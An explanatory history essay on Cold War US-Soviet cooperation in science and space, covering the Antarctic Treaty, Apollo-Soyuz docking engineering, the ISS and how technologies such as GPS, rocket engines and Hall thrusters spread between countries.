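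Sharing was least consistent for data from instruments launched on rockets. Soviet scientists published findings from their satellites but were reluctant to share raw signals and tracking data, and this hurt their own research. Their second satellite, launched in November 1957, carried radiation counters, but it flew highest over the southern hemisphere, out of range of Soviet receivers. Australian scientists recorded the signals there. The usual story is that the Australians would not hand over the recordings without the code to read them, which Moscow refused to provide. In May 1958 the American physicist James Van Allen announced that belts of radiation surround the Earth, based on data from American satellites.

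The United States also kept an experiment secret. In August and September 1958, its navy exploded three small nuclear devices high above the South Atlantic to see whether they would create an artificial radiation belt. Explorer 4, a satellite publicly presented as part of the Geophysical Year, measured the effects. The government said nothing until the *New York Times* broke the story in March 1959. Scientists in both countries were therefore exchanging real data while the most militarily useful data stayed secret.

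### The Antarctic Treaty

The Geophysical Year's most lasting political result came in Antarctica. Twelve countries ran research there, and the United States had a station at the South Pole while the Soviet Union had one deep in the interior. In 1957 an American meteorologist spent the winter at Mirny, the main Soviet base, and a Soviet meteorologist spent it at the American base Little America. Seven of the twelve countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised no country's claim.

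All twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and requires the parties to exchange plans, staff and results as far as practicable. It does not settle the territorial claims, but nothing done while it is in force can strengthen or weaken them. A country could therefore build a research station without its rivals having to treat it as an attempt to claim territory.

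The Antarctic Treaty also lets each original party inspect any other's stations at any time. American observers visited Soviet stations in early 1964, little more than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In the same period, the Soviet government was refusing to allow as many inspections on its own territory as the United States wanted for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Admitting inspectors to Antarctica was a much smaller concession, because the Soviet Union kept no missiles there. The scientists who wintered together had shown that cooperation in Antarctica was practical, but the treaty also depended on both superpowers wanting little from the continent.

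## How did the two space programmes cooperate while they competed?

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to keep missiles out of Antarctica, but both used converted missiles to put their first astronauts into orbit, so any offer to cooperate in space raised the question of what the other side would learn about weapons. NASA, a civilian agency, ran the public US space programme from 1958. The Soviet Union drew no clear line between civilian and military work. Its rocket forces conducted every launch, according to *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

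In January 1961 President Kennedy invited the Soviet Union to work with the United States on weather forecasting, communications satellites and probes to Mars and Venus. Soviet officials said disarmament had to come first, according to the study's second chapter, *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*. They softened this position later that year. In February 1962, when John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, Khrushchev sent congratulations and suggested closer cooperation.

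### The agreement of 1962

Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, negotiated with Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who was also an artillery general. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the later Apollo-Soyuz flight, describes their first meeting, in New York on 27 March 1962. Blagonravov quickly dismissed an American proposal for experiments with high-altitude balloons, saying his country disliked balloons. American balloons had been dropping propaganda leaflets over Eastern Europe. He also worried about a US Air Force plan to put 350 million short copper threads into orbit as radio reflectors.

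In May, Dryden asked a State Department official whether Kennedy wanted true cooperation or only propaganda, and was told that the president would go as far as the Soviets would. On 8 June, in Geneva, Dryden and Blagonravov agreed on three projects, none of which required engineers from either country to handle the other's hardware. The two countries would exchange data from their weather satellites over a direct link, coordinate satellite launches to map the Earth's magnetic field, and bounce radio signals off Echo II, a large American balloon satellite with a metal coating.

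NASA and the Soviet Academy confirmed the agreement in letters dated 18 and 30 October 1962, shortly before and after the worst days of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had ordered officials to take no further action on it until the crisis was settled, so the public announcement was delayed until 5 December.

Military and political authorities on both sides watched the scientists. The Department of the Air Force's *Dryden-Blagonravov Talks Status Report* (1963) mentions that a lieutenant colonel had helped write the American position paper on weather data. It also says that satellite data had to reach forecasters within six hours of the observation to be useful. In May 1963 Blagonravov could not get all three projects approved because the Soviet Academy first wanted to hear from him in person, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*.

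Dryden believed he was dealing with a liberal group of Soviet scientists whose government had let them see what they could arrange. Arnold Frutkin, NASA's head of international programmes, doubted that technical talks could ever be free of the party line. He thought scientists behaved much like other patriotic citizens when their country needed them, whatever they believed about the unity of science. The later history of the agreement mostly supports Frutkin, since progress depended on what the Soviet government would release.

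### What the agreement delivered

NASA launched Echo II on 25 January 1964. It inflated in orbit to a diameter of 41 metres, and Soviet observatories watched and photographed the inflation, which American stations could not follow for the whole orbit. In 34 sessions of radio tests, the Jodrell Bank telescope in England transmitted to an observatory at Gorky, in the Soviet Union. The Soviet side declined to transmit back and sent no radar data, although it had never promised any. Dryden told the Senate in 1965 that the tests had been useful practice in organising a joint project, and warned against attaching much importance to the technical results.

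The weather link opened in October 1964 between Moscow and Suitland, Maryland. Officials called it the "cold line" to distinguish it from the emergency hot line of 1963. American meteorologists found that the Soviet data arrived late and were poorer than they had expected. This was partly because of secrecy and probably also because the Soviets lacked equipment to process the data. In the spring of 1965 Dryden cabled Moscow twice to ask what Blagonravov intended to do about the problem, according to *Status of US-USSR bilateral negotiations*, a memorandum from the files of the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency. The link improved later in the decade and stayed open until 1984.

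In the magnetic project, the two sides exchanged readings from ground observatories but none from satellites. The negotiators added a joint survey of space medicine in 1964. It came out in 1975, after Soviet contributors had taken up to two years to reply to letters. Dryden described the whole arrangement as "limited coordination of programs and exchange of information rather than true cooperation". By the time he died in December 1965, NASA's head, James Webb, was mainly concerned with reaching the Moon first.

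### Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon flight

In May 1961 Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. In 1962 Khrushchev told the editor of the American magazine *Look* that a joint trip was technically possible, but that the military character of space rockets was the obstacle. On 20 September 1963 Kennedy asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition, and proposed exploring a joint expedition with the Soviet Union.

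The moment looked favourable. In July the two governments and Britain had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. There were also rumours of a joint flight, partly because the British astronomer Bernard Lovell had just returned from a tour of Soviet observatories.

The Soviet government never formally answered. In October Khrushchev said that his country had no current plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon, and Soviet leaders did not approve a landing programme until August 1964. Congress, meanwhile, used NASA's budget to bar the agency from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent. Many members had voted for Apollo to beat the Soviet Union. On 12 November Kennedy ordered NASA to prepare proposals for cooperation, including on lunar landings, but he was assassinated ten days later.

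Khrushchev's son Sergei said decades later that his father had at first refused because American visitors would have seen how weak the Soviet missile force was, but that by November 1963 he was beginning to favour the idea. No document confirms this. Even if Khrushchev had changed his mind, the two governments would have had to divide the work on large rockets while aiming missiles at each other, and Congress had already objected. Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, went back to small first steps.

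### Medals on the Moon and an orbit by telephone

Astronauts and cosmonauts got on better than their governments did. Coe's *Rendezvous on Earth* (2022) treats 1967 as the turning point in these friendships. That January, a launch-pad fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts, and in April Vladimir Komarov died when his Soyuz spacecraft's parachute failed. NASA offered to send astronauts to Komarov's funeral, but the Soviet government declined.

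The astronaut Frank Borman toured the Soviet Union in early July 1969. The widows of Komarov and of Yuri Gagarin, who had died in an air crash in 1968, gave him medals that had belonged to their husbands. Apollo 11 carried the medals to the Moon later that month, along with a patch from Apollo 1. Buzz Aldrin nearly forgot to leave them there. He was already on the ladder back into the lunar module when Neil Armstrong reminded him, and he tossed the packet containing them onto the ground.

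Three days before Apollo 11 lifted off, the Soviet Union launched Luna 15, an unmanned probe meant to collect lunar soil and bring it back before the Americans did. Borman telephoned Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy, to ask whether the probe might get in the astronauts' way. Keldysh sent the probe's orbit and assured him that the paths would not cross. Moscow normally disclosed little about a flight in progress, so this was a concession, though it did not hurt Soviet chances in the race. Luna 15 crashed on the Moon while Armstrong and Aldrin were still on the surface.

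Many in Congress expected the American victory in the race to the Moon to make the Soviet Union more willing to cooperate. Soviet officials instead maintained that there had never been a race.

### Three grams of dust

The next Soviet soil collector, Luna 16, brought back 101 grams in September 1970 from the Sea of Fertility, a plain that no Apollo crew visited. In January 1971 NASA and the Soviet Academy agreed to exchange samples, and NASA's *U.S.-Soviet Agreement* (1971) announced that both sides had confirmed the deal by letter that March. In June the Soviet Union gave NASA about 3 grams from Luna 16 and received about 3 grams each from Apollo 11 and Apollo 12.

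The Americans gave 6 grams and the Soviets 3, but the American samples were only about a hundredth of one per cent of the roughly 56 kilograms brought back from those two landings, while the Soviet Union gave 3 per cent of its stock. Weight was a poor measure of the samples' value, because geologists can date a rock or identify its minerals from a few grains, and each laboratory wanted samples from places its own country had not reached. The samples also could not be made into weapons. The two sides repeated the exchange after later Luna flights.

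The same agreement covered weather satellites, research rockets, the natural environment and space medicine. Soviet negotiators had wanted general wording, but the Americans remembered how little the 1962 agreement had produced and insisted on specific tasks and joint working groups to carry them out.

### How the two sides agreed to dock

In May 1970 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal to develop a common docking mechanism, so that either country could rescue the other's crews. The 1969 film *Marooned*, in which a cosmonaut helps stranded astronauts, helped inspire the proposal, according to *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS.

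It is less clear why Moscow agreed after a decade of refusals. Some observers thought it wanted technical help, because a Soyuz had failed to dock in 1968 and another attempt had apparently failed in October 1969. Others pointed to politics, because talks on limiting nuclear missiles had begun in November 1969 and the period of reduced tension known as détente was starting. Soviet writers gave the political explanation.

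President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement to cooperate in space at a summit in Moscow on 24 May 1972. It ran for five years and provided for an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft to dock in 1975. The original idea was for Apollo to visit a Soviet Salyut space station, but a month before the summit Soviet engineers said adding a second docking port to the station was impractical.

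### Two cabins with different air

The crews could not simply open a door between the spacecraft. Soyuz cosmonauts breathed ordinary air, a mix of nitrogen and oxygen, at sea-level pressure (about 101 kilopascals). Apollo astronauts breathed pure oxygen at about 34 kilopascals. This gave them enough oxygen and let NASA build a lighter cabin, but that cabin could not hold sea-level pressure in space. Filling Soyuz with pure oxygen at sea-level pressure would have created the conditions of the Apollo 1 fire.

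A cosmonaut who went straight into Apollo would have risked the bends, the illness that divers get when they come up too fast. Nitrogen dissolves in the body in proportion to its pressure in the lungs. If the surrounding pressure falls quickly, the nitrogen comes out as bubbles. A rough measure of the danger is

R = (pressure of dissolved nitrogen) / (surrounding pressure after the move)

Nitrogen contributes about 80 kilopascals to the pressure of normal Soyuz air, so R would have been 80/34, or about 2.3. To be safe, a cosmonaut would first have had to breathe pure oxygen for about two hours to wash the nitrogen out, which would have used up much of the time for visits.

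Soviet engineers agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz to about 69 kilopascals while the craft were docked and to raise the share of oxygen to about 40 per cent. This left about 41 kilopascals of nitrogen, and R fell to about 1.2 once the cosmonauts' bodies had adjusted. Soviet specialists also developed a new fabric for the cosmonauts' clothing, because their usual material would have burned fiercely in Apollo's oxygen.

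The remaining difference required an airlock. NASA built a docking module, a cylinder about three metres long with a hatch at each end. It flew to orbit under the Apollo spacecraft, where a lunar lander used to go. After launch the crew turned Apollo round, docked with the module and pulled it free. To visit Soyuz, two astronauts entered the module, closed the hatch behind them and let in nitrogen until the pressure matched that in Soyuz. Then they opened the far hatch. On the way back they let gas out and replaced it with oxygen.

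### A docking ring without a male and a female side

Earlier spacecraft docked with a probe on one craft and a cone-shaped socket on the other, so two craft with probes could not join. This made the design unsuitable for rescue, because nobody can know in advance which ship will need help. The American and Soviet engineers therefore designed a system they called androgynous, in which both halves had the same shape and either could play the active role. The latches sat around the rim, which left the middle clear for a tunnel.

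Each half carried a movable ring with three guide plates that flared outwards. The active craft extended its ring while the passive craft kept its ring retracted. At contact, the plates slid between one another and aligned the rings, and small latches caught. Shock absorbers behind the active ring absorbed the remaining motion. The active craft then retracted its ring, pulling the two hulls together, and strong hooks closed to compress the seals and make the joint airtight.

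Only the parts of the two docking mechanisms that touched had to match. Behind those parts, the American engineers used hydraulic shock absorbers, while the Soviet engineers, led by Vladimir Syromyatnikov, used gears and electromagnetic brakes. Each side could therefore build its own half without sharing the design of the rest of its spacecraft.

Soyuz 19 lifted off on 15 July 1975 with Alexei Leonov and Valeri Kubasov. Apollo followed about seven hours later with Thomas Stafford, Vance Brand and Donald Slayton. Apollo carried far more fuel, so it manoeuvred to meet Soyuz. The craft docked on 17 July, 225 kilometres up, with the American ring active. Over two days the crews visited each other and carried out five joint experiments. In one, Apollo backed away and blocked the Sun so that the cosmonauts could photograph the faint gas around it. The craft then docked again with the Soviet ring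 active, which showed that either ring could take the active role.

### What each side had to reveal

NASA already published a great deal about its spacecraft, so the Soviet Union had more to disclose. In June 1971 the three cosmonauts of Soyuz 11 died on the way home, and NASA needed to know why before it let Americans aboard a Soyuz. Soviet engineers explained that a valve had opened too early and let the air out. They also had to account for new failures. Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a space station in August 1974, and in April 1975 a rocket fault forced two cosmonauts to make an emergency landing.

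Some Americans still had doubts about Soyuz. *The Partnership* reports that in 1974 the magazine *Aviation Week*, drawing on conversations with NASA astronauts, called the spacecraft's design marginal and in some respects inferior to that of Mercury, the capsule Glenn had flown. According to the book's foreword, communication gave the project more trouble than technology did. The crews spent much of their training learning each other's language.

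Soviet openness had limits. The Soyuz 16 crew rehearsed the flight in December 1974, with the new ring and the lowered cabin pressure, but NASA heard about the launch only afterwards. The following April, however, the American crew became the first Americans to visit the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet television showed the launch of Soyuz 19 live, its first live broadcast of a launch. Supporters of the project counted this openness among its main results.

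### The fear of technology transfer

Critics in the United States called the Apollo-Soyuz flight a costly space circus and a "250 million dollar handshake". They also argued that the Soviet Union would gain American technology and look like an equal of the United States, which had beaten it to the Moon. NASA put the cost at $214 million, not counting a spacecraft and a rocket, together worth another $100 million, left over from the Moon landings.

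The best-founded version of this worry was about methods more than equipment. Some experts told the Office of Technology Assessment that Soviet engineers had learned how NASA managed complex projects and had gained valuable information on command and control. Such knowledge is hard to withhold over years of joint meetings, and it could help an organisation that builds missiles. Others thought the Soviet side had gained little. In 1980 the Congressional Research Service found "no evidence to date of any harmful effects from any technological giveaway" by either side.

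That is reassuring about hardware but less conclusive about methods, because a better-run Soviet missile project would not have looked like a copy of anything American. By 1985 nobody had done a dedicated study of technology transfer through space cooperation. Hardware later went from Russia to the United States, when NASA's space shuttles used a Russian development of the ring.

### American experiments on Soviet satellites

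In May 1977 the two governments renewed the 1972 agreement and began to plan a visit by an American space shuttle to a Salyut station, assuming a first flight in 1981. The shuttle could carry heavy loads to and from a Salyut, which could stay in orbit for years. But in 1978 the White House began to question whether it wanted another showy joint mission, and officials gradually shelved the project. Cooperation shrank further after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan responded by letting the space agreement lapse in 1982.

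Biologists kept working together all the same. The Soviet Union launched satellites that carried rats, plants and other organisms into orbit for days or weeks and brought them back. American experiments flew on Cosmos 782 in 1975, Cosmos 936 in 1977 and Cosmos 1129 in 1979. NASA had ended its own biological satellites and flew no crews between Apollo-Soyuz and the first shuttle in 1981. The Soviet flights therefore gave American biologists access to orbit they could not get at home. On Cosmos 936, some rats lived in a centrifuge, which let researchers test whether artificial gravity could prevent the harm that weightlessness does to bone and muscle.

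In December 1983, Cosmos 1514 carried two monkeys and four American medical devices into orbit. The two countries' space agreement had lapsed more than a year earlier, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard three months before the flight. Scientists had planned the work before 1982, and the Reagan administration let old projects finish but started no new ones, so the work continued under arrangements between NASA and the Soviet Academy. By 1984 Soviet officials were saying that even contacts between individual scientists could not continue without a new agreement. The two governments signed one in April 1987.

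A satellite rescue system also survived. Since 1982, American and Soviet satellites had picked up emergency beacons from crashed aircraft and ships in distress, under an agreement that included Canada and France. The four countries extended the agreement in October 1984. Canada and France's involvement made the cooperation easier to continue, because neither superpower had to present it as a favour to the other.

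### Finding the nucleus of Halley's Comet

Halley's Comet returned in 1986, about 76 years after its previous visit. The Soviet Union sent two probes, Vega 1 and Vega 2. The European Space Agency sent Giotto to pass much closer to the nucleus, the lump of ice and dust at the comet's centre. To save money, NASA had dropped plans for its own probe.

Astronomers could not tell Giotto's controllers precisely where to aim, because a cloud of gas and dust hid the nucleus from telescopes on Earth and predictions of its position could be wrong by several hundred kilometres. Giotto was meant to pass only about 540 kilometres from the nucleus. The two Vegas would arrive first, on 6 and 9 March, and their cameras could see the nucleus from less than 10,000 kilometres away.

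A picture from Vega gave the direction from the probe to the nucleus. To work out the nucleus's position, the navigators also had to know exactly where Vega was, and Soviet tracking was not accurate enough. NASA's large antennas in California, Spain and Australia tracked the Vegas more precisely. The European controllers combined NASA's tracking with camera data from Soviet scientists and corrected Giotto's course. The remaining error was about 40 kilometres. On 14 March Giotto passed the nucleus at 596 kilometres and took the closest pictures of a comet up to then.

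The United States and the Soviet Union had no space agreement with each other in March 1986. The four space agencies, including Japan's, coordinated through an informal group, and NASA and the Soviet programme each dealt formally with the Europeans. The Soviet Vega probes also carried three instruments from American laboratories. One arrived inside a West German package and two went through Hungary, while Soviet media ignored or denied the American contribution. Working through third parties allowed each government to cooperate without admitting it.

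### The space station after 2014 and 2022

The end of the Cold War transformed the conditions for working with Russia in space (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) and made much larger projects possible. American shuttles began docking with the Russian station Mir in 1995. The first part of the International Space Station (ISS), a Russian-built module that NASA had paid for, went up in November 1998, and crews have lived there since November 2000. Canada, Japan and European countries are also partners.

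The designers of the International Space Station made its two main parts, one Russian and one American, depend on each other, so neither country can easily detach its part and operate it alone. The Russian part has the engines that raise the station's orbit, while the American part supplies most of the electricity and the gyroscopes that normally keep the station pointing the right way.

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government on 2 April but exempted the ISS. It had little choice, because it had retired its shuttles in 2011 and its astronauts could reach the station only in Soyuz capsules, at around $70 million a seat. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister in charge of space, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline instead. Russia still sold the seats, and NASA kept buying them until the American company SpaceX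 began carrying crews in 2020.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended many other projects, including a joint European-Russian Mars rover mission due to launch that year, but the ISS continued. An American astronaut came home in a Soyuz at the end of March. In July, NASA and its Russian counterpart agreed to exchange seats without payment, so that each spacecraft would carry someone able to run the other country's part of the station. That month the new head of the Russian agency announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but in 2023 Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

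### Did joint flights improve relations?

People who favour cooperation in space often claim that it made the Cold War less dangerous. The Space Review's *Space isn't all about the "race"*, an essay on the American and Chinese Moon programmes, says that American-Soviet work on space law and technology built trust and eased tensions. Its examples are the treaties and the docking, but these show only that the two countries cooperated.

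The order of events suggests that better relations usually came before cooperation in space. Khrushchev's offer in 1962 followed a wider Soviet turn towards exchange with the West, the docking agreement came during détente, and Russia joined the space station after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion in 1985 and found little evidence that cooperation in space could bring about détente or substantially improve relations. While the crews were preparing to dock in the mid-1970s, and in the years just after, both countries expanded their military space programmes, and the Soviet Union began a second round of anti-satellite weapons tests.

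CSIS rejects the view that Apollo-Soyuz was a product of détente, because scientists and officials had been working towards something like it since the late 1950s. That work explains why NASA had a proposal ready, but not the timing of the agreement. Moscow had turned down or ignored most such proposals for ten years, and accepted this one as relations were improving.

The flight did not protect détente. *Howdy partner!* (Ellis, 2018) examines how supporters tried to win over the public with the image of "space brotherhood", a natural kinship between astronauts and cosmonauts. They failed, and opponents used the same imagery to mock détente as a fantastical escape from problems on Earth. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, an American account written about two years after the invasion of Afghanistan, attributes the collapse of joint work to the invasion. The invasion did the most damage, but plans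 for the shuttle visit had begun to fade a year earlier.

It is harder to rule out a smaller benefit, that relations would have been worse without the joint work. American officials learned things about the Soviet programme that they could not have found in published sources, and some engineers who had worked together in 1975 met again on the projects of the 1990s. The ISS has kept American and Russian flight controllers in daily contact through two crises, although this contact did not prevent either crisis.

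## Who ended up with the knowledge that the space race produced?

Joint flights accounted for very little of the space technology that crossed borders. American law required NASA to publish its results, and American agencies offered satellite services to other countries. Russian companies sold engines after the Soviet Union dissolved, and engineers read their rivals' books. But governments withheld some knowledge for decades.

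How long a technology took to spread gives a rough idea of what held it back. The delay runs from its first successful use to the date when people outside the country or armed forces that developed it could use it too. Some technologies have two end dates, because a country can often buy a service long before it can build the equipment.

### Publication by law

On 29 July 1958, less than ten months after Sputnik, President Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA. NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958) requires the agency to run the country's civilian space activities, involve scientists in planning scientific measurements, and "provide for the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination of information" about its work and results. Congress later moved many of the law's provisions into title 51 of the United States Code, according to GovInfo's *National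 Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1958), and the duty to disseminate information is still in force there.

The word "appropriate" left room for secrecy. NASA could withhold classified information, and it had to tell the armed forces about discoveries of military value. Work on weapons and military operations went to the Department of Defense, which had no comparable duty to publish. The law also aimed to keep the United States a leader in space technology, so Congress evidently thought the country could publish most of its civilian results and still stay ahead.

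Some results came out quickly. In September 1969, less than two months after Apollo 11 returned, NASA began sending Moon samples to research teams in the United States and abroad, and the teams presented their findings at an open conference in Houston the following January. Software took longer. NASA had paid for NASTRAN, a program designed for spacecraft that calculates how a structure bends and vibrates. The agency received it in 1968 and released it to the public in 1971, and car makers were soon using it. Running it required a large computer and trained engineers, so publication helped rich countries most.

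### Weather pictures and telephone calls

The United States launched the first successful weather satellite, TIROS 1, in April 1960. In December 1963 NASA launched TIROS 8, which could broadcast its pictures directly to the ground as it passed overhead. Forecasters in any country could receive the pictures free and without permission, using an aerial, a radio receiver and a machine that printed each picture line by line. The United States gained prestige from sharing the pictures, and its forecasters needed other countries' ground observations anyway.

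The US Air Force also had weather satellites from 1962, mainly to find out where the sky was clear enough for spy satellites to take photographs. It kept them secret until 1973.

Communications satellites spread through a business arrangement. Telstar, built by the American telephone company AT&T, relayed television across the Atlantic in July 1962. Two years later the United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded INTELSAT to own and run a worldwide satellite network. Its first satellite entered service in 1965. Members shared the costs and revenue, and countries that could not have afforded their own satellite got international telephone and television links.

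The United States set INTELSAT's terms through its representative, Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962. Comsat managed the network and at first held about 60 per cent of the votes. Other members disliked this, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 cut Comsat's share to 40 per cent.

INTELSAT shared knowledge of ground stations freely. American and British engineers taught other countries to build and run them, even specifying which reference books should be on the shelves. In 1972 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling a ground station to China because it would improve the Chinese army's communications, but an American company supplied the equipment anyway. In 1978 the emergency hot line between Washington and Moscow began to run partly through INTELSAT, and by 1979 there were INTELSAT stations in Cuba and the Soviet Union.

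The United States was more guarded about rockets because of their military use. Until 1983 every INTELSAT satellite was launched from Florida. From 1965 American policy was also to refuse help to foreign communications satellites that would compete with INTELSAT. When France and West Germany needed a rocket for their satellite Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. Symphonie was launched in December 1974. The French government concluded that Europe needed its own rocket. That rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979, and in October 1983 an Ariane launched an INTELSAT satellite.

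### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation began with an American study of a Soviet satellite. In October 1957 two physicists at Johns Hopkins University, William Guier and George Weiffenbach, recorded Sputnik's radio signal. The Doppler effect made the signal's pitch drop as the satellite passed, and they worked out the orbit from the shape of the drop. A colleague realised that the calculation works in reverse, so someone who knows the orbit can use the signal to find their own position. The US Navy used this idea for Transit, a system that let missile submarines fix their positions. Transit was in service by 1964, and the government opened it to civilian ships in 1967.

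The Global Positioning System (GPS), which replaced Transit, measures distances instead. Each satellite broadcasts the time, and a receiver compares it with the time of arrival:

c × (arrival time − sending time) = distance to the satellite + c × (error of the receiver's clock)

Here c is the speed of light. The receiver has to find four unknown numbers (its three coordinates and its clock error), so it needs signals from at least four satellites. If a satellite's broadcast time is off by a ten-millionth of a second, the measured distance is off by 30 metres.

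The US military launched the first GPS satellite in February 1978. After the Soviet Union shot down a stray Korean airliner in September 1983, President Reagan promised that civilians everywhere could use GPS free of charge. But in 1990 the Pentagon began adding small errors to the civilian signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, 22 years after the first launch.

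The US armed forces still have their own encrypted GPS signals. The Soviet Union began launching a rival system, GLONASS, in 1982, and China completed worldwide coverage with its BeiDou system in 2020. Neither government was willing to let its armed forces depend on a signal that the United States could degrade.

### Pictures of the ground

Landsat 1, launched in July 1972, was the first satellite designed to photograph the world's land for civilian use. Canada and Brazil soon paid to receive its images directly, but for most people price was the main barrier. Congress handed sales to a private company in the 1980s, and a single image came to cost more than $4,000. In 2008, 36 years after the launch, the US government made the whole archive free. Demand rose from about 50 images a day in the best year of sales to several thousand a day.

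Much sharper pictures than Landsat 1's had existed since August 1960, when the American spy satellite programme Corona recovered its first film from orbit. Corona's later cameras could show objects about two metres across, while Landsat 1 could not distinguish anything much smaller than 80 metres. Clinton released the Corona photographs in February 1995, long after the programme had ended and after the Soviet Union, which it had been watching, had ceased to exist. Archaeologists now use the pictures to find ancient roads and settlements that farming or building has since destroyed.

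### Rescue beacons

Cospas-Sarsat, named for its Russian and English acronyms, is the rescue system that outlasted the two countries' space agreement, which ended in 1982. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France agreed to set it up in November 1979, a month before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Its satellites locate a distress beacon from the Doppler shift of the beacon's signal, much as Guier and Weiffenbach had tracked Sputnik. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in June 1982. That September it located a light aircraft that had crashed in western Canada, and rescuers reached the three survivors.

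The service worked across borders almost as soon as it existed. Each country had a practical reason to share it, because a satellite can detect a beacon only when it passes overhead, and more satellites mean a shorter wait. A distress signal also reveals nothing about the satellite that picks it up except that it has a radio receiver.

### Rocket engines for sale

The Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in one important kind of rocket engine. Large engines need powerful pumps, driven by hot gas from a small burner. In the main engines of the American Moon rocket, much of that gas left through the nozzle and added little thrust. Soviet engineers fed it into the main combustion chamber instead, which wasted no propellant and let the chamber run at a higher pressure.

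The difficulty was keeping the engine from catching fire. Too much kerosene in the small burner produces soot that clogs the engine, but with too much oxygen, the hot gas can set metal alight. Soviet engineers chose excess oxygen and developed alloys and coatings to withstand it, and engines of this type were flying by the early 1960s. Most American engineers thought the method impractical.

One designer, Nikolai Kuznetsov, built such engines for the Soviet Moon rocket, the N1. The government cancelled the rocket in 1974 and told him to scrap the engines, but he stored dozens in a warehouse. An American company, Aerojet, bought them in the 1990s. Two of them powered the first flight of the American Antares rocket in April 2013, about forty years after they were built. In October 2014 an engine on another Antares failed seconds after lift-off and the rocket exploded.

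A newer Russian engine, the RD-180, did better. Lockheed Martin chose it for its Atlas rockets in 1996. It first flew in May 2000, 15 years after the larger Soviet engine it was based on, and later launched many American military satellites. Russian companies needed the money, and the US government preferred that they sell engines to Americans rather than missile skills to Iran. The deal included the right to make the RD-180 in the United States, but nobody did. Blue Origin's BE-4, the first American-made engine of this general type to send a rocket into orbit, flew in January 2024. By buying the RD-180, the United States got the engine's performance much sooner than the ability to make it.

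### Thrusters and capsules

Hall thrusters followed a similar path. These are small electric engines in which a magnetic field traps electrons and an electric field shoots out charged atoms of a gas such as xenon. The push is only about the weight of two sheets of paper, but the exhaust leaves at around 15 kilometres a second, against about 3 for the chemical engines that satellites commonly use. The share of a satellite's mass that it has to spend as propellant is

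1 − e^(−Δv/v)

where Δv is the total change of speed it needs and v is the speed of the exhaust. A communications satellite needs roughly 750 metres a second over 15 years to hold its position. That takes 22 per cent of its mass with the chemical engine and 5 per cent with the Hall thruster.

Researchers in both countries worked on the Hall thruster in the 1960s, but the Americans largely dropped it. A Soviet group under Alexei Morozov at the Kurchatov Institute, where the British had measured the T-3, got a thruster into orbit on a weather satellite in December 1971. In 1991 American specialists went to the Soviet Union to test a thruster themselves because they doubted the published figures. The first American satellite with a Hall thruster, an experimental NRO craft, flew with Russian hardware in October 1998, almost 27 years after the Soviet one. The delay ended as the Soviet programme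 ran out of money.

In 1995 Russia also agreed to sell China technology from the Soyuz spacecraft, including life-support equipment and spacesuits, and two Chinese astronauts trained near Moscow. China's Shenzhou spacecraft has the same three-part layout as Soyuz, although it is larger and Chinese engineers designed much of it themselves. In October 2003, Yang Liwei became the first person to reach orbit in a Shenzhou, 36 years after the first crewed Soyuz flight. A Shenzhou first docked in 2011, using a ring that closely resembled the Russian version of the one engineers had designed for Apollo and Soyuz.

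### A Soviet book and American stealth aircraft

A rival can also gain knowledge from an open publication, without a sale or an agreement. One striking example came out of Cold War radar research rather than the space programme. In 1962 a Moscow publisher brought out *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, a book by the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev on how metal objects scatter radio waves. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971, and the translation is unclassified and approved for public release.

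A radar wave that strikes metal drives an electric current along the surface, and the current sends out the echo. The usual way to estimate the current was to treat each lit spot as part of an endless flat sheet:

j₀ = (c/2π) n × H₀

where j₀ is the current density, H₀ the magnetic field of the incoming wave, n a direction at right angles to the surface, and c the speed of light. This works well in the middle of a large panel but fails close to an edge. Ufimtsev wrote the real current as j₀ + j₁, where the correction j₁ is normally significant only within about a wavelength of an edge, bend or point. He found the echo from j₁ by comparing each edge with that of an infinite wedge, for which physicists already had an exact solution. He then added up the contributions, including waves that travel from one edge to another.

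The correction matters most for an aircraft that reflects very little. A designer can tilt flat panels so that their main reflections go away from the radar. Much of the remaining echo comes from the edges, and the older method gets that part wrong.

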